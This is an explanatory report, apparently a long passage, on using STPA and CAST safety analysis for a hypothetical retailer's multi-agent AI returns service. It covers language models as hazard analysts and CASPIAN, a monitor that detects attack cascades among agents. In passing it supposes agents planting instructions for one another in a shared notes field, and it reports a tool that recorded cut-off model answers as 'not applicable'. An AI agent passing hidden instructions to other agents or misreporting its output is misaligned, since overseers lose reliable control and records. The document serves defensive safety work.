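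Fixing a hazard can also make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. Once the retailer's software refuses second payments, the double refund can't happen, but the software can log each refusal. If it refuses 40 refunds in a year because the customer already had the money, the prediction was right, and the retailer can estimate that the fix saved $2,400 (40 × $60). To check predictions when a fix leaves no record, engineers could run the agents in a simulation with the safeguard switched off.

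The study also needs to compare STPA with another method, because a high score means little if an ordinary design review would have done as well. With few incidents, the two methods would be hard to tell apart. Suppose the retailer has 20 incidents in its first year, of which STPA predicted 15 and a design review of equal length predicted 11. STPA's share is 75%, but with so few incidents the true figure could plausibly lie between 51% and 91%.

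The comparison between the two methods is weaker still, because it depends entirely on the incidents that one method predicted and the other did not. If both predicted the same nine, STPA alone predicted six and the review alone predicted two. If the methods were equally good, each of those eight incidents would be like the toss of a coin, and a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time:

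2 × (1 + 8 + 28) ÷ 2⁸ = 74 ÷ 256 ≈ 0.29

With four times as many incidents in the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 8, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. One retailer might need four years to collect that many, and it would probably have replaced its agents' model several times by then. Several companies could collect that many in a year if they were willing to share their failures with one another. The aviation specialists' remarks about manufacturers and regulators suggest that someone would have to give the companies a reason to share.

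## Checking an analysis for gaps and keeping it current

The retailer has to decide by launch whether its analysis is good enough to rely on, but comparing predictions with later incidents takes a year or more. Before launch, a reviewer can check how the team produced the list and estimate how much it left out.

### Links from loss to constraint

A reviewer can pick any rule in the invented returns service and trace it back to the loss it is meant to prevent. For example, software refuses any refund that would bring the total above the amount owed. This rule enforces a constraint on the refund agent. The constraint exists because the agent could pay for a return that the payment service has already paid, which is an unsafe control action. That action leads to an overpayment (H-1), which leads to a loss of money (L-1). If the reviewer can't trace a rule to a loss, either the rule is unnecessary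 or it guards against something that the analysis left out.

Working down from the losses exposes other gaps. L-2, the loss of privacy, traces to H-3, and the retailer's list has only one entry for H-3, private information emailed to the wrong address. No entry covers private information that leaves by another route, such as a purchase order in which the stock agent tells a manufacturer who returned the shoes and why.

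Engineers often keep these links in a spreadsheet, which is tedious to maintain. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) store each entry as code instead, so that software can follow the links. They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether 75 pairs of losses and hazards from the *STPA Handbook* belonged together. The model found every link in the handbook and proposed some extra ones. For a radiation therapy machine, half of the links it proposed were not in the handbook, but at least one of these looks like an omission in the handbook, since exposing a non-patient to radiation can clearly injure them. This is a good use of a language model because an engineer can reject a wrong link in seconds.

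### A standard for STPA

In March 2025, the engineering standards body SAE International issued J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*. The 42-page standard defines the terms, the steps and the expected deliverables. A company can cite it in a contract, and its listed uses include keeping software services such as Google Maps reliable. Vernacchia (2025), in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*, explains that every sub-step has objectives, activities and required documents. The standard also covers facilitators and an implementation plan, which sets out who takes part, when reviews happen and how the team checks quality.

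Vernacchia chaired the task force that wrote J3307, which drew on people from more than 47 companies over five years. Vernacchia's *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* (2025) reports that about 95% of the task force's members practised STPA. The standard therefore reflects long experience with the method but probably little scepticism about it. A team can also produce every required document and still miss the double refund.

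In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe using J3307 to audit a troubled project. A government had paid for several years of STPA on an information system whose failure would have serious consequences. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the results disappointed the sponsor, who had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. The auditors read the team's documents, interviewed staff and assessed 70 items on a scale from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). They judged two items not applicable and gave 57 of the others a 0, ten a 1, one a 2 and none a 3. The project scored 12 of 204 possible points, about 6%.

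The team had used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required activities. Thomas and Young identify three main causes:

- no experienced facilitator to control the scope, pace and quality of the work
- no formal STPA training for the team
- no implementation plan

The project began before J3307 existed, so some of the zeros may only mean that the team didn't write a document that no one had requested. The slides don't give the scores item by item, so a reader can't separate those cases from more serious omissions. Still, the remedies take little time compared with several years of wasted work. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of teaching, followed by a first project with a facilitator. They say the US Air Force team followed these steps in about one to two weeks before its flight test of the AI-controlled drone.

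### When the team gets the blame

Thomas, who helped develop STPA, and Young, who created its version for security, value the audit partly because the sponsor might otherwise have concluded that "STPA doesn't work". If supporters blame every failure on the team that applied STPA, no result can count against the method.

Poor conformity to the method may still explain the project's problems, because a team that skipped most of the steps hasn't tested the method. But one audit of a project already in trouble can't settle this. A sceptic would want auditors to score projects before anyone knows how they turned out, and to include ones that succeed. If successful and failed projects have similar scores, poor conformity doesn't explain the failures. Google's partial analyses, for example, might also score badly, yet they find real flaws.

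Even if the team was at fault, the method is part of the problem. If talented engineers can spend years on STPA without useful results when no expert is helping them, a company should budget for one. The retailer could ask an outside facilitator to attend the first sessions, then have someone else review the result.

### Why analysts disagree

Trained analysts also produce different lists. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) examined whether analysts using STPA and two related methods got the same results when they repeated an analysis (reliability) and whether their results matched a benchmark (validity). STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were weak to moderate. The three methods didn't differ significantly, so a company would gain little consistency by switching between them.

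STPA did better in another comparison. McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, found that it had the highest hit rate of four methods and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, as in the car-braking study, each method had only one analyst.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* notes that analysts with different perspectives draw different control structure diagrams, which strongly influence everything they find later. The paper suggests that fixed modelling steps and a minimum set of questions make results more repeatable.

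A company can also make use of the disagreement between analysts by combining their lists. Dallat, Salmon and Goode report in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that Net-HARMS, another method that Hulme and colleagues tested, had high validity when they pooled the participants' analyses. This may not hold for STPA, but with any method one analyst's list can fill gaps in another's. The retailer should therefore consider using two small teams that work separately instead of one large team.

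### Estimating what both teams missed

Two separate lists also allow an estimate of how many entries neither team found. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose one team finds 30 unsafe control actions, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. Together they have 30 + 24 − 18 = 36. The estimated total is:

total = first team's entries × second team's entries ÷ entries in common = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

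The second team found 18 of the 30 unsafe control actions on the first team's list, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the unsafe control actions that exist, its 24 entries imply a total of 40. The two teams found 36 between them, which would leave four unfound.

The estimate depends on what counts as a match. If a stricter reviewer accepted only 15 matches, the teams would have 39 distinct entries and the estimated total would be 48, leaving nine unfound. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a program that matched entries by shared words had a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points lower than one that compared meanings. A retailer that relied on word matching could greatly overestimate how many entries its teams had missed.

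Shared blind spots, by contrast, make the estimate too low. The formula assumes that the second team is equally likely to find an entry whether or not the first team found it. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious entries and miss the obscure ones. Suppose the service has 60 unsafe control actions, but 20 of them involve instructions that agents leave for each other in the notes field, a channel missing from both teams' diagrams. The teams find 30 and 24 of the other 40, with 18 in common. The formula still gives a total of 40, which implies that four entries remain unfound, when the actual number is 24.

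In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues found such a blind spot in a London service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, held separate workshops on the same day. One used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks. The other used SWIFT, a form of brainstorming based on "what if" questions, and found 61. Counting partial matches as half, the researchers estimated that about 190 risks existed, of which the two groups had found roughly 110.

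Both workshops largely missed the risks that arose when patients moved between services, which earlier investigations and interviews strongly indicated were the most serious. Even so, nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Both groups had worked from the same diagram, which stopped at the edge of what the service controlled. The estimate of 190 is therefore probably too low, and it doesn't show where to look for the missing hazards.

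The retailer should have each team draw its own control structure, even though this makes their lists harder to compare. It should not stop looking just because the estimate of missing entries is low. An estimate of 20 is a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of four is only weak evidence that the search is nearly finished, and one of those four could cost more than the other 36 combined.

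### Language models as analysts

STPA produces so many entries that engineers have tried using language models for part of the work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions (20 × 4 types) and 320 loss scenarios (80 × 4 classes).

Early attempts to use language models for hazard analysis were discouraging. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber had a model analyse a simple water heater, and two people experienced in STPA judged its answers. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that fewer than half of the answers were correct.

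In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. The model could analyse all the losses in a few minutes for under $2. It drew attention to problems the researchers say they would not otherwise have anticipated, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or dangerous conditions.

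The model was worse at deciding what belonged on the list. One of the 50 hazards is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which is a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. The list is also several times the handbook's suggested limit. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and warn that developers without safety training might rely too heavily on the model and analyse the system superficially. Their worked example shows how much a model can produce, but it has no human-only analysis for comparison, so readers can't tell how much the model misses.

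Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested quality more directly. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's brakes, along with losses and hazards from the handbook, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA judged the results.

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
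| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is less impressive than it looks. The researchers included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those systems instead of the aircraft in the diagram, including one about a satellite that can't collect scientific data. The annotators still marked all 22 as correct and useful. Another scenario reads "Structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity", which gives an engineer nothing to design against. The handbook is also public, so the example may have been in the model's training data.

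*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), which applies STPA to an analysis tool, describes errors such tools make: citing safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, writing constraints too vague to test, giving one model's verdict with unwarranted confidence, and keeping no record of which prompt produced which entry. The researchers wrote 21 rules against errors like these and tested them on 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score rose from 1.03 without the rules to 1.85 with them. With a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest instead, the average was 1.05.

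The number of unsafe control actions listed also depended on the model. With the same system description, instructions and settings, GPT-4o listed 48 and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 248. No safety engineers independently scored the analyses, so we don't know how many of the 248 were useful. In another test, DeepSeek V3 cut off eight answers midway, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The tool logged the reason, but an engineer reading only the list could mistake the technical fault for a judgement that there was no danger.

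GPT-4o is well behind current models, which would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a reviewer would still have to ask what is missing, even from a longer and more fluent list.

### When the analyst and the agent share a model

If the retailer uses the same model to run its agents and to analyse them, the analysis may miss mistakes that the agents make. It won't miss all of them, since a model that misreads "03/04" during a return may still mention ambiguous dates when an engineer asks what could go wrong. It is more likely to miss weaknesses that nobody knows to ask about, such as the way the label "Candidate recovery key" influences GPT-5.6 Luna's retries.

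Repeated runs of one model can make an incomplete analysis look complete. In the tests of the analysis tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 unsafe control actions in each of three runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed almost twice as many for the same system. Treating two identical lists of 128 as the work of separate teams would give an estimated total of 128 × 128 ÷ 128 = 128, which would wrongly suggest that nothing was left to find.

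The retailer's staff should therefore write their list before they see the model's, since they may stop looking once they have a long list. For the second list, the retailer should use a model from a different company than the one that made its agents' model. This reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, because companies train their models on much of the same text. The retailer still needs its fault-injection tests to see how the deployed model behaves.

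### Changes that reopen an analysis

An analysis describes the system as it was when the team drew it. The table lists changes after which the retailer should revisit the analysis.

| Change | What to reopen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | Every scenario in which an agent makes the decision, and the fault tests | The new model reacts differently to a missing reply. |
| New tool | The control structure, the list of commands, and combinations with existing tools | A tool that searches old orders gives the message agent more private information to leak. |
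| New permission | The contexts for that command, and any limits on it | The approval threshold rises from $200 to $500. |
| New supplier | The worst-case assumptions, and scenarios in which commands go astray or have the wrong effect | The new payment company keeps request keys for one hour instead of 24. |
| Higher volume | The time budget, spending cap and supervisor's workload | Returns triple after a holiday. |

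Analysts can use the links between entries to estimate how much work a change requires. Canny (2026), in *Leveraging Simulation and Automation for STPA*, proposes using them to measure the effect of a change automatically. The company behind the idea, MathWorks, sells engineering software and describes itself as early in its use of STPA. The retailer's table has eight unsafe control actions, each with four broad scenarios. Three of these actions involve the command "issue refund", so a new payment company would mean reviewing 12 of the 32 scenarios again. At 15 minutes each, that would take three hours, compared with eight for the full set.

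Searching the links finds only the places where the old analysis mentioned the old part. For example, the new company's one-hour keys also make a two-hour pause dangerous, but the search misses this because the entries for "pause deployment" have no link to "issue refund". Someone still has to ask what the new part connects to that the old one didn't.

Some changes happen without the retailer deciding to make them. A provider can alter a hosted model without notice, so the retailer should record the version it uses and repeat a fixed set of tests every week. Return volume can also grow gradually. At 4,000 returns a day, about 17 requests are in progress at once, which makes 136 possible pairs. At 12,000 a day, about 50 requests would make 1,225 pairs, so two agents would be roughly nine times as likely to change the same product's stock count at the same moment.

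The analysis also depends on assumptions that can become false even if the design does not change. Each assumption needs an owner and a clear warning sign.

| Assumption | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About one reply in 10,000 goes missing. | Two go missing within an hour. | Stop automatic retries and investigate. |
| The payment service ignores repeated keys. | A weekly trial in its test system pays twice. | Hold all retries for a person. |
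| Staff notice a duplicate within 30 minutes. | They take longer to find a planted one. | Lengthen the hold. |
| Agents use the notes field only for facts. | A note tells another agent what to do. | Stop agents from reading the field. |

The first threshold is based on the 0.0167 missing replies an hour that the retailer expects with 167 returns an hour. Two or more in the same hour would occur by chance about once in 7,200 hours, or 300 days, so the warning would rarely be a false alarm.

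### Detecting a cascade in operation

Monitoring each assumption separately can miss a cascade that nobody predicted. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cascades in the pattern of influence among agents. The software estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It does this for messages, shared memory, tools and task execution, then combines the results into a matrix with a row and a column for each agent.

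Two numbers summarise the matrix. The first, λ₁, measures the strongest pattern of influence in the system, and λ₂ measures the second strongest. The gap between them is:

gap = 1 − λ₂ ÷ λ₁

In ordinary teamwork, influence may rise briefly but the gap stays wide. In a cascade, influence grows and the gap narrows as separate patterns start to reinforce each other. For example, if λ₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and λ₂ from 0.2 to 0.9, the gap (1 − λ₂/λ₁) falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The software then checks for either a sudden change in the pattern or a spread across several channels, and also for a path through the agents with no weak link. If these checks don't immediately settle whether this is a cascade, the software keeps watching for 1 ÷ gap turns, rounded up, which is three turns here.

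Venkatesh and colleagues ran 558 attacks and 169 harmless tasks in four agent frameworks, producing 2,908 records. At a setting that raised false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, CASPIAN detected 86.8% of attacks in the AutoGen framework, and caught 79.2% within five turns. The best rival that works during a run detected 64.5%. The paper's detection rates for another framework, LLM Debate, are inconsistent, at 84.2% in the comparison with rivals but only 71.8% to 76.1% in the breakdown by attack type.

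The returns service would be a harder test because all the cascades in the experiment began with a deliberate attack, whereas the double refund begins with a lost reply and continues through ordinary exchanges between agents. Five turns is also too long to wait if money leaves within seconds, so the retailer would still need its hold on refunds.

False alarms would also be a problem. If each return counted as one run, a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 200 a day. With ten real cascades a day, only about 4% of alarms would be genuine, and the supervisor would soon ignore them. For overpayments, the retailer can do better by comparing each payment with the amount owed. CASPIAN might be more useful afterwards, for finding where a cascade started. On one of the two sets of tests, it identified the right starting agent in 86% of cases in AutoGen.

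### Drift in accepted practice

Staff can also weaken a sound analysis by gradually getting used to exceptions, as in the patterns FRAM suggested for the coding agent. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the Challenger disaster, called this the normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* describes four mechanisms behind it, and the table shows how they apply to the returns service.

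| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | Returns service |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Engineers who wanted to delay Challenger's launch had to prove that it was unsafe. | Staff must justify each refund they hold, but not each one they release. |
| False assurance from success | Each safe flight with eroded seals made the next one easier to approve. | A quarter without duplicates becomes a reason to shorten the hold. |
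| Information that doesn't travel | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally and didn't report them. | Staff correct stock counts by hand, and the engineers never hear about it. |
| Weakening oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. | The team that runs the agents also decides whether they passed their tests. |

The paper argues by analogy with three well-documented disasters. Its authors acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Many organisations probably drift and then correct themselves without anyone writing about it. Still, a simple calculation demonstrates the second mechanism. If a cascade occurs once every 250 days on average, the retailer has about a 70% chance of getting through its first 90 days without one, so a clean first quarter is poor evidence that the hold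 is unnecessary.

Small changes are hard to judge one at a time. Boeing expanded the authority of the 737 MAX's flight-control software in stages, and each stage was assessed as acceptable. If the retailer raises its approval threshold by $25 every two months, no single increase looks important, but after two years the threshold is $500. Reviewers should compare each proposal with the settings in the original analysis rather than with the current ones. The paper also recommends that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them up through a channel separate from the managers under pressure to deliver.

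### Learning from incidents with CAST

When something goes wrong, investigators can use CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a companion method to STAMP. They draw the control structure as it was when the failure happened and ask why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or a responsibility that nobody held.

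Suppose the retailer switches to a payment company that keeps request keys for only an hour. One evening replies stop arriving, and the supervisor pauses the agents for two hours. When they resume, the refund agent retries 42 refunds that had already gone through. The outside software allows the retries because they reuse the original keys, but the payment service no longer has those keys, so it pays the refunds again. At $60 per refund, the loss to the retailer is $2,520.

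| Controller | Why its action seemed reasonable |
|---|---|
| Refund agent | It had no replies, and its instructions said that a retry with the same key was safe. |
| Supervisor | The written procedure required a check of the payment records only after a pause of more than 24 hours. |
| Engineers | They had tested repeated keys with the new company, but only a minute apart. |
| Purchasing manager | Nobody had said that the lifetime of a key mattered, so the manager compared fees. |

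Using CAST, the retailer can trace the double refund to the purchasing decision, where nobody was responsible for checking the new supplier against the old assumptions. If the investigation stopped at "the refund agent paid twice", the retailer might rewrite the agent's instructions instead.

The investigators should then compare the incident with the STPA results. If the scenario is missing, they need to find out which step failed to produce it. If it is there but nobody acted on it, the problem is how the retailer sets priorities. Here the scenario was already on the list, but its 24-hour limit applied to the previous supplier, so the retailer needs a better trigger for updating the analysis.

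CAST also has weaknesses. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared it with two other methods in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* and found no meaningful overall difference in how consistently analysts repeated their own results. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, they call for more research before investigators use such methods with confidence. For a costly incident, the retailer could have two people investigate separately and compare their findings, as it did with the teams that listed unsafe control actions.

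It can also practise on near misses, such as duplicate payments that the outside software refuses and logs. A short CAST analysis of a few of these each month would show which assumptions are failing before they cause a loss.
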